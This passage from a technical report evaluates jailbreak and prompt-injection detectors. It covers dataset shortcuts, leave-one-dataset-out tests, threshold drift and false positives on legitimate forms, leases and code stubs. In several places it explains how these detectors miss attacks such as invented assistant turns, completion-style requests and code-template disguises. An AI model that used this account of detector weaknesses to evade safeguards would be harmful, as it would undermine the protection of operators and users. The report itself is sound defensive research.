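| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 7.4 seconds |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 50.0% | 1.5 seconds |
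| GPT-5-mini | 0.813 | 0% | 83.2% | 7.1 seconds |

The default model is the fastest. It catches no attacks if the operator allows it to flag at most 20 of the 2,000 harmless conversations, even though its AUC is 0.928.

Tied scores are the likely reason. If more than 20 harmless conversations share the highest confidence score, every threshold that catches an attack also flags more harmless conversations than the limit allows. The default model's precision supports this explanation, because it is 96.8% at detection rates of both 80% and 90%, as it would be if one threshold produced both figures.

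In a sample with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, the false-positive rate $F$ follows from the detection rate $R$ and the precision $P$:

$$F = R \times \frac{1 - P}{P} = 0.90 \times \frac{0.032}{0.968} \approx 0.03$$

The default model can therefore catch about 90% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 3%. On a service with one attack per 1,000 legitimate conversations, only about 3% of the flagged conversations would be attacks.

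#### Why the scores may be too high

OpenAI took the attacks from three public collections, one of which, Red Queen, supplied 14,000 of the 18,673 available. It generated the harmless conversations by having GPT-4.1 expand single prompts, each labelled as neither adversarial nor harmful, into five-turn dialogues.

The two groups may therefore differ in length, subject and writing style, none of which makes a conversation an attack. Such a feature is called a shortcut when it predicts the label. A leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains a classifier on all datasets but one and tests it on the remaining one, can help expose shortcuts. OpenAI's documentation describes a prompted language model rather than a classifier trained on these collections, so the model is less likely to have learned features specific to them. It could still score higher because of such features if the harmless conversations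 are unusually tidy.

Another doubt is that GPT-4.1 was both the writer and the highest-scoring judge, so it may easily recognise its own dialogues as ordinary. This can't fully explain its score, since GPT-5 did almost as well.

The larger problem is that the harmless dialogues were expanded from ordinary prompts, so they probably include few pasted transcripts, imported chats or lists of worked examples. These are the harmless conversations that most resemble pre-populated context, and the benchmark provides little evidence about false positives on them. The benchmark also does not report separate results for invented turns, so its detection rates are only indirect evidence of how well they are detected.

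### The signals on legitimate prompts

The signals would wrongly flag four common uses. A developer who wants a model to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative places three sample reviews in the history, each followed by an assistant turn with the correct label, so that the model copies the pattern. A journalist pastes an interview into a message and asks for a summary. A user moves a chat about a kitchen renovation from one company's assistant to another's. Another developer begins the reply with an opening bracket to get the output in a particular data format.

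| Legitimate use | Role markers in a user message | Assistant text absent from the server's record | Change of style | Agreement to a forbidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the history | No | Yes | Likely | Unlikely |
| Pasted interview | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Imported chat | No | Yes | Likely | Unlikely |
| Reply begun to fix its format | No | Yes | Too short to judge | No |

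Each use triggers at least one signal. The origin check is accurate in every row, but it would raise an alarm in three of them if the service treated missing turns as attacks. Only the last signal is rarely triggered, because it concerns what the assistant supposedly agreed to. It could still flag a safety researcher who pastes in a failed conversation to find out what went wrong, if the detector also reads transcripts inside user messages.

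A service that can identify which turns it can't verify has milder options than blocking them. In tests by Giovanny and colleagues, a simple refusal rule cut the adoption of false premises to 2.4% but ruined between 33% and 100% of harmless turns. The service could instead keep an imported chat and pass it to the model as user text, reserving the assistant role for replies it can verify. This would reduce the influence of invented turns but not remove it, because models don't reliably treat the roles differently. The user with the kitchen renovation could continue the chat, and the detector could judge the imported turns by their content.

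## Whether detectors work on prompts unlike their training data

A detector is trained on known prompts but used on new ones, and it usually makes more errors when the new ones are of a different kind. Generalisation is its ability to keep working despite such differences. Researchers can test this on a dataset from another source, with different subjects, layouts and writing habits, or on prompts from a later period, because attackers and ordinary users both change what they type. The hardest test is against an attacker who observes the detector's decisions and revises the attack in response. A detector that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

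### How blanks can become a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 jailbreaks, 200 of them with blanks, and 10,000 ordinary questions, none with blanks. Logistic regression will give blanks a large positive weight. Because every training prompt with a blank is an attack, each increase in that weight improves the fit to the training data, and only a penalty on large weights or the end of training stops the increase. Blanks are then a shortcut, because they predict the label only when the training data leaves out harmless prompts with blanks, such as leases and forms.

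Testing on a random split doesn't reveal whether a detector will flag harmless prompts that contain blanks. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the prompts for testing, that fifth will contain about 40 jailbreaks with blanks and 2,000 questions without any, so a rule that flags blanks will produce no false positives. Cross-validation has the same weakness. It divides the data into several parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the others, but every part comes from the same sources.

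This shortcut is easy to create by accident, because people who share jailbreaks often share a template with a bracketed placeholder for the harmful request. Piet and colleagues kept only the templates from one website that had this placeholder, and added it to most of the templates from another collection. They then replaced every placeholder with a request before training their detector. Otherwise, the detector could have recognised most of the jailbreaks by the placeholder, which attackers replace before use.

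A leave-one-dataset-out test can expose a shortcut, such as treating blanks as a sign of a jailbreak, if one of the datasets contradicts it. For example, if the developer adds a dataset of leases with blanks, the false positives will appear in the round that leaves the leases out. If no dataset contains legitimate prompts with blanks, the test will not reveal this shortcut in any round.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

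In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, direct harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The detectors were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Most of the results come from logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the user's message.

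For each dataset $D_i$ in the whole collection $\mathcal{D}$, the test computes

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a classifier trained on everything except $D_i$. Fomin merged two datasets that shared the same password task, which left 17 rounds. The results for four models were as follows:

| Model that supplied the activations | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with a dataset left out | Reported gap in points |
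|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of about 16.9 points, which rounding doesn't explain.)

At an AUC of 0.996, a random attack scores below a random legitimate prompt about once in 250 comparisons, and at 0.912 about once in 11. A conventional test set did not reveal the drop, because its prompts came from the same sources as the training data. With Llama, the AUC on such a set was 0.997.

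Part of the drop may come from Fomin pooling the scores from all the rounds. Each round used a different classifier, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in every round. However, accuracy on individual datasets also fell. On Jayavibhav, a mixed set of attacks and legitimate prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from that source and 69.1% when it had not. On SafeGuard, another mixed set, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

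Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only legitimate prompts, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin checked for this by looking only at five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the classifier hadn't been trained on the dataset being tested.

#### Differences between datasets

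The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. Reading the activations at a later token raised detection on HarmBench to 65.0%, but reduced it from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail-Inject. On InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

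The false alarm rate also varied with the source of the legitimate prompts. The Llama probe flagged 17.4% of e-mails from Enron, a collection of company correspondence, compared with 0.4% of prompts from Dolly. When the probe's training data included other Enron e-mails, it flagged only 0.8% of the Enron e-mails in the test.

The other datasets may explain why. LLMail-Inject contains only malicious e-mails, and BIPIA, which includes e-mails with planted instructions, is 95% malicious. With Enron left out, the probe may have learned that the layout of an e-mail indicates an attack, much as the developer's detector learned that blanks do. Fomin did not test this explanation. If it is right, a probe trained without leases could likewise mistake harmless leases for attacks.

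#### What the test leaves out

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% without AdvBench and HarmBench, while detection of jailbreaks barely changed. Hawkins and colleagues similarly concluded that a jailbreak is less likely to be detected the more its strategy differs from the others.

Testing a detector on goals left out of its training data can be a milder test than using unfamiliar formats. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, a detector for jailbreaks that conceal their goal. When goals such as fraud were held out within a single dataset, FrameShield's performance dropped relatively little in most cases. Prompts from one dataset can share the same framing even when their goals differ, so a detector could pass this test and still fail on an unfamiliar format.

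### Features that depend on one dataset

To find possible shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature ideally represents one recognisable pattern, such as role play or garbled text. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features and measured how much each weight depended on any single dataset:

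$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention, $r_j$, is the lowest ratio of $w_j^{(-i)}$ to $w_j$. Suppose a feature for blanks has a weight of 2.0, which changes to 1.9, 1.8 or 0.2 depending on which of three datasets is left out. Its retention is 0.2/2.0, or 0.1, so its weight depends almost entirely on one dataset. Retention is negative if leaving out a dataset switches the feature from indicating attacks to indicating legitimate prompts, or the reverse.

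Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama and 22 (44%) with Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. With Llama, the share falls to 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% at 0.7.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active on legitimate prompts about as often as on attacks, or not much less often. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks, so they looked useful until Fomin left out the dataset that made them look that way. Blanks would belong with these six if most of the attacks containing blanks came from one dataset.

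A feature can have low retention without being misleading. If only one dataset contained harmful partial procedures, for example, a feature that correctly recognised them would lose its weight when that dataset was left out.

#### Why removing the shortcuts changed little

Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier reduced its average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes the tiny change to the remaining features, which supply much of the same information. In a detector for completion requests, for example, the words "fill in" and a form's headings could partly replace a count of blanks. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Some left-out datasets may simply contain attacks unlike any in the training data.

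Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier to ignore the source of a prompt. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source reduced accuracy the most. Removing 16 random directions reduced it by only 0.02 points on average, so information about the source seems to overlap with information about whether a prompt is an attack. Removing the source directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting every sign of format from a detector's input could likewise prevent false positives on some prompts but remove useful evidence on others.

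A follow-up from the same company, David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), found a partial improvement. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, then read the model's activations at the end of that instruction. When they held out each of 13 benchmark datasets in turn, the AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points with a Llama model, 3.2 with Gemma and 0.6 with Qwen. The labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", so most of the gain came from asking for a classification at all. David and Fomin do not claim that this closes the gap.

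### A test of sentence form

The closest published test of whether detectors use format as a shortcut looks at sentence form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. Probes for seven models detected between 0% and 30.5% of harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not in the training data.

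The researchers suspected that the probes had learned how the harmful questions were phrased. To test this, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful words while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless sentences from two of the datasets without changing their meaning, the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%.

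This is good evidence that harmless text can trigger a detector because it has the form of a harmful request, but it doesn't show that structure alone was responsible. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to prefer replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals, which may have produced some odd sentences. Rephrasing could have made those sentences more natural as well as changing their structure. The training data was also much narrower than Fomin's. It came from only two datasets, so the detector could have used almost any difference between them as a shortcut.

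Simple word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracies between 84% and 100%, so high accuracy there didn't require any understanding of harm. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models themselves were at least 96.5% accurate on two harmful and two harmless datasets. The researchers did not report this test on the altered sentences, so it is unclear whether asking directly would have avoided the false positives.

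### Detectors that read only the text

Fomin also tested five detectors that don't use activations from the protected model. Two are Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, two are ProtectAI and Deepset classifiers fine-tuned to recognise prompt injections, and the fifth is Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to label each input as safe or unsafe. The last column shows how many jailbreaks the probe caught when Fomin set its threshold to give the same false-positive rate, with each dataset left out in turn.

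| Detector | Harmful requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% | 55.6% |
| Llama as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 4.4% | 62.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 4.2% | Not reported |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | 82.4% | Not reported |

The Deepset detector caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of legitimate prompts. It was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a legitimate prompt, so a flag is almost no evidence of an attack. The ProtectAI detector caught most jailbreaks but none of the harmful requests.

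No detector did well at everything, and the probe did not always beat the text-based detectors. At the lowest false-positive rate, PromptGuard 2 caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the text-based detectors were already trained, possibly on some of the tested prompts, while the probe never trained on the test dataset.

Results for related products can also differ greatly between studies. Piet and colleagues found that the original PromptGuard caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks in their own collection at a false-positive rate of 1%. The version, attacks and threshold all differ from Fomin's, so neither figure reliably predicts performance on a new service.

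The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of detector. In another of Fomin's tests, Llama-3.1-8B detected between 11% and 93% of planted instructions, depending on which of four prompts it was given. The highest rate came from a prompt that told the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 18.9% of legitimate inputs.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

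Even if a detector ranks new prompts well, its old threshold may be wrong for them. An operator usually sets the threshold on a sample $C$ of legitimate prompts:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores in a sample of legitimate prompts exceed. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags 5% of the sample. It flags 5% of other legitimate prompts only if their scores have a similar distribution.

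In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detection thresholds using prompts from the Dolly dataset, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. A threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the legitimate prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. NVIDIA's perplexity rules could have a similar problem, because the legitimate prompts used to test them also included Dolly.

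Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate closer to the target, but it also revealed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack, in some cases despite a high AUC. Changing MTK's stored examples could improve detection of one kind of attack but weaken detection of another. Adding harmful completion requests to a detector's examples might therefore make it worse at catching other jailbreaks, so a developer would have to retest the detector on all of them.

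Qiu and Li found a similar trade-off when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. Compared with a conventional classifier, their prototype detector reduced the average false-positive rate from 47.31% to 32.63%, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 16.74% to 26.05%. Even the lower false-positive rate, about a third of legitimate prompts, would make a detector unusable on most services.

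### Detection over time

Piet and colleagues studied drift, the gradual change in prompts over time, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate prompts dated from February to December 2023. The legitimate prompts came from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub.

The other 3,000 were partly simulated. The researchers recovered old copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak templates, and drew ten templates for each day. Half of the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate beginners, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each template.

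They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month and tested it on the following nine. One version stayed fixed. A second was retrained each week on all the data so far, using its own labels for the new prompts. A third, for comparison, was retrained each week with human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed.

| Training after the first month | Missed at a 1% false-positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
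|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's version could still recognise slightly altered templates, which then became training examples for the next version. In the last month, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at the lower false-positive rate, compared with 5.5% for the fixed detector.

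These results probably overstate how well a detector would do against real attackers. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks used only 74 templates, about 41 jailbreaks per template, so many later jailbreaks repeated a template from the training data with a new request. Detection would be harder on a service where attackers often write new templates.

Self-training also needs enough labelled data at the start. When the researchers labelled only the first week by hand, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without any retraining. It could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also made it worse, and that version missed 2.2% with a full month of initial labels.

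#### Attacks of a new kind

The self-trained detector did badly on jailbreaks generated by two programs, GCG and AutoDAN, whose attacks were absent from its training data. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 14% of GCG attacks and 10% of AutoDAN attacks. Retraining the detector on its own labels wouldn't help much, because it would add most of these attacks to its training data as legitimate prompts.

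Piet and colleagues designed a slower check for these cases, called active monitoring. When a model gives a harmful reply, another model separates the prompt into template and payload. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. On the main dataset, it detected 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 1%.

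Active monitoring works only if the template can be reused. A partial procedure often can't be reused because its steps belong to one request. If the monitor inserts a different request among those steps, the model may ignore it and complete the original procedure. In that case, every reply will show the same kind of harm and the monitor will dismiss the prompt. The researchers also excluded jailbreaks written for a single purpose from their dataset, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitor detects completion requests of this sort.

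#### Attackers who adapt

Neither study tested its detectors against attackers trying to evade them. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and Fomin warns that doing well on a left-out dataset does not show robustness to adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including twelve in one study that Fomin cites.

### What this implies for blanks and completion wording

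No published study seems to have tested how well detection of blanks or completion wording works on new datasets or on prompts from later periods, so the conclusions here are inferred from results on other kinds of prompt. The most likely failure is a false positive on an unfamiliar type of document, such as a lease.

Detectors are also likely to miss some harmful prompts, because a harmful request to finish a procedure may resemble neither the role-play jailbreaks nor the direct questions in the training data. Adding more prompts from the same sources wouldn't necessarily reduce either error. A developer would do better to collect harmful and harmless completion requests from several sources and hold out each source in turn for testing.

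Self-training could make a detector rely more on a shortcut. If a detector learns from the first month's labels that blanks indicate attacks, it will label later leases with blanks as attacks and train on those mistakes. The overall false-positive rate could hide these errors, so an operator who retrains this way should have people label a separate sample of prompts with blanks.

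## False positives on legitimate fill-in tasks

Many people work with forms, worksheets and unfinished code, and a detector that treats completion requests as suspicious will sometimes block their prompts. The table gives five examples.

| Who sends it | Typical request | Signal that could misfire | Harm of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Sentences with a word missing from each, plus a request for the answers | Density of blanks | The class has no exercise or answer key |
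| A lawyer | A lease with empty spaces for the names and the deposit | Bracketed placeholders, or a long and predictable text | A client waits, or the lawyer fills in the lease by hand |
| A programmer | A stub, which is a function with a name but no working code | A completion verb, or the code itself | A coding tool stops halfway through a task |
| A technician | A maintenance checklist with an unreadable step | Empty numbered steps next to words about hazards | The technician guesses the step or skips it |
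| A researcher | Half-finished sentences for a language experiment | Text that breaks off | Some test items have no result |

Some legitimate fill-in prompts would score higher than most attacks. The exercise "She ____ bread every Sunday" has one blank in five words, or 20 per 100 words, compared with about four per 100 in the bread recipe with a missing step. A language teacher may also write the exercise in French, which makes NVIDIA's perplexity rules less reliable.

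A programmer's stub can trigger several signals in three lines:

```
def roasting_time(weight_kg):
    """Return the roasting time in minutes."""
    # Complete this function
```

There is some evidence from real legal documents. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless texts from four specialised fields. Two detectors flagged about 25% of the legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights, but about 1% of the financial texts and almost none of the medical ones. The 25% is a rough estimate for one of the two detectors, because its results on legal texts varied widely each time the researchers retrained it. Court documents are not forms, but they share a formal vocabulary with leases and contracts.

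A detector's block can be harder to get around than a model's refusal. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes recover from a refusal by rephrasing, but a prompt that a detector blocks never reaches the model. A lawyer filling in a lease may not know that the placeholders caused the block, and can't easily remove them from a document that needs filling in.

Blocks can also distort research without anyone noticing. Suppose a psychologist sends a model 1,000 half-finished sentences, 100 of them about violence, and the detector blocks 40 of the violent ones and none of the others. The overall loss is only 4%, but the results are much less informative about violent sentences than the psychologist intended.

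### The effect of rare attacks

Even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than detections when attacks are rare. NVIDIA's length rule, which flags long and fluent prompts, detected 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of other prompts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 1 in 1,000 is an attack. The rule then flags about 312 of the 1,000 attacks and 74,300 of the 999,000 legitimate prompts:

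$$\text{precision} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.3119}{1{,}000 \times 0.3119 + 999{,}000 \times 0.0744} \approx 0.4\%$$

For every attack it catches, the rule flags about 238 legitimate prompts. A higher detection rate would hardly help, because even if the rule caught every attack, only 1.3% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. At the present detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half of the flagged prompts to be attacks.

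Much more accurate detectors have the same problem. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But they calculate that if there were one attack per 999 harmless prompts, only 7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

Wrongly flagging forms would barely raise the detector's overall false positive rate. If prompts from people filling in forms make up 2% of a service's legitimate prompts and the detector flags 5% of them, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

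The errors also tend to fall on the same people. A teacher's ten worksheets probably have the same layout, so a detector may well flag all of them or none. If it instead flagged 7.44% of prompts independently, someone who sent ten would have a 54% chance of at least one being flagged.

### Unit 42's test of three platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives figures for commercial products. Unit 42 is the research laboratory of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells its own AI protection. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have changed considerably since then.

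Unit 42 tested three unnamed cloud platforms, each running the same language model with every safety filter at its strictest setting. It used 1,000 benign prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had succeeded in earlier tests. The table shows how many prompts the input filters blocked. The last column, which is not from Unit 42, applies the blocking rates to a service with one attack per 1,000 prompts.

| Platform | Benign prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked | Precision if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack |
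|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 35% |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 13% |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) | 0.7% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks and 125 more benign prompts than Platform 2. A less strict setting would probably reduce its false positives, but Unit 42 didn't test how many jailbreaks the platform would then miss.

The figures for Platform 1 are uncertain. One error in 1,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.56%, and at that rate precision would fall to about 9%. Unit 42 also reports that the platform blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreaks and missed 51, but doesn't account for the other seven.

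Platform 3's 131 errors were 95 mathematics questions, 25 code-review requests, 6 factual questions and 5 image prompts. All seven errors on the other two platforms were code-review requests. Unit 42 suggests that the filters may mistake some keywords or formats in code for an attack.

The benign prompts came from four collections, covering photography, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code. Unit 42 doesn't say how many came from each. If the shares were equal, Platform 3 blocked 38% of the mathematics questions. None of the four was a collection of fill-in tasks, so the test didn't measure a false-positive rate for worksheets, leases or stubs. Code review is the nearest category, but it usually involves existing code.

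Filters on the model's replies were much less disruptive, blocking at most two harmless replies on any platform. When Unit 42 turned off the input filters, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. Of the 14 it answered, the three platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8. The sample is small, but it supports judging a completion request by the model's reply when the service can wait for that reply.

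### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

A test that uses only attacks and ordinary questions can make a detector look better than it is, as *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) also argues. Li and Liu gave an early demonstration of this in *InjecGuard* (October 2024). They built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections. One of the prompts asks whether it is safe to "ignore" a warning in some code.

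To find trigger words, the researchers ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and checked the prompts by hand.

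The table shows how eight detectors did on NotInject, on other harmless prompts and on attacks. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, a general model, to act as a detector.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
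| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI's detector flagged 43.4% of the harmless prompts with trigger words in NotInject and 48.6% of the attacks, so a flag on a prompt with such words was almost no evidence of an attack. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right every time. This makes random guessing, which would be right half the time, a poor baseline for Li and Liu to compare the results with. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the NotInject prompts, but it also missed most of the attacks.

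InjecGuard, in the last row, is the researchers' own detector. After training it once, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while its detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

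Earlier in its training, the researchers noticed that some layouts, such as tables and configuration files, were rare among the training attacks, so they added artificial attacks in 17 formats. The detection rate rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject prompts flagged also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%. A developer who added harmful forms with blanks to the training data without adding harmless ones might see a similar increase in false positives.

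The remedy's test may have been easier than a test on real users' prompts, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and the 1,000 extra training prompts, using one to three suspicious words or tokens in each. InjecGuard still flagged 14.3% of the other harmless prompts, which is far too many for most services.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the earlier paper under a new name. It reports a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model, compared with 30.8% in the original. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* lists PIGuard as the maintained successor.

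Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma and a new detector called LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts. Granite, the most affected detector, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of prompts with three. Small changes can still bring false positives back. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one detector to a set of rules raised false positives on NotInject from 3 to 13.

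NotInject concerns prompt injections, but *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes the same problem in jailbreak detectors. One example is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them. None of this evidence concerns blanks. The method behind NotInject compares words, so it could find "complete" or "fill in" but would probably miss an empty line on a form.

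### Why a block rate needs a harmless comparison

A detector can reach a high block rate by blocking nearly everything. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a setup on Google's Gemini models that had the best safety figure in one of their experiments but refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless prompts.

They also show that a low block rate can be misleading. They tested two text-only detectors, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on 100 harmful requests, first as ordinary text and then as pictures of the same text. WildGuard's blocks fell from 100 to 0 and Llama Guard 3's from 81 to 0. The detectors also blocked none of 200 harmless prompts shown as pictures. The software never passed any picture to them, so the drop doesn't show that they are bad at recognising harm in pictures.

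For text prompts, Zhang and colleagues report the difference between the block rates for harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless rates below are calculated from those differences. The "hard" prompts are harmless ones selected because they look harmful.

| Detector | Harmful prompts blocked | Hard harmless prompts blocked | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
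| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |

WildGuard's likelihood ratio on hard prompts is only 1.3, compared with 8.1 for Llama Guard, although WildGuard looks better in the first column alone. In *Safety Reconstructed*, it flagged no more than 2.65% of any part of NotInject, so its results also depend heavily on which hard prompts a tester chooses.

Another of their experiments used a kind of completion request that places a harmful request inside a code template and asks the model to complete the code. WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 such attacks on each of two models, and the models themselves refused another 34 and 35. A study that reported only the total would make WildGuard appear to have blocked more than twice as many attacks as it did.

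The 28% rate is one of the few published figures for a detector on attacks written as completion tasks. The template also disguises the words of the request, so the completion form itself may not have caused the misses. Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in the same disguise, so their results don't show how often WildGuard would block a programmer's ordinary code stub.

### A matched-pair test for completion requests

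No published benchmark of harmless completion requests seems to exist. The nearest large collection is the set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*. The set contains 78,710 prompts, according to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), but it mixes many tactics.

A matched-pair test could measure the effect of blanks directly. It would use the four kinds of prompt described earlier, but keep the content the same when it changes the form, and the reverse. The restaurant chain could build one set like this:

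| | Harmless content | Content the chain withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "What goes into a tomato sauce?" | "What goes into the house sauce?" |
| Completion form | A recipe card headed "Tomato sauce" with blank lines | The same card headed "House sauce" |

The tester would write several hundred such sets and measure the share of prompts that the detector flags in each cell. If $F$ is that share, two differences matter most:

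$$\text{cost of the form} = F(\text{form}, \text{harmless}) - F(\text{direct}, \text{harmless})$$

$$\text{discrimination} = F(\text{form}, \text{harmful}) - F(\text{form}, \text{harmless})$$

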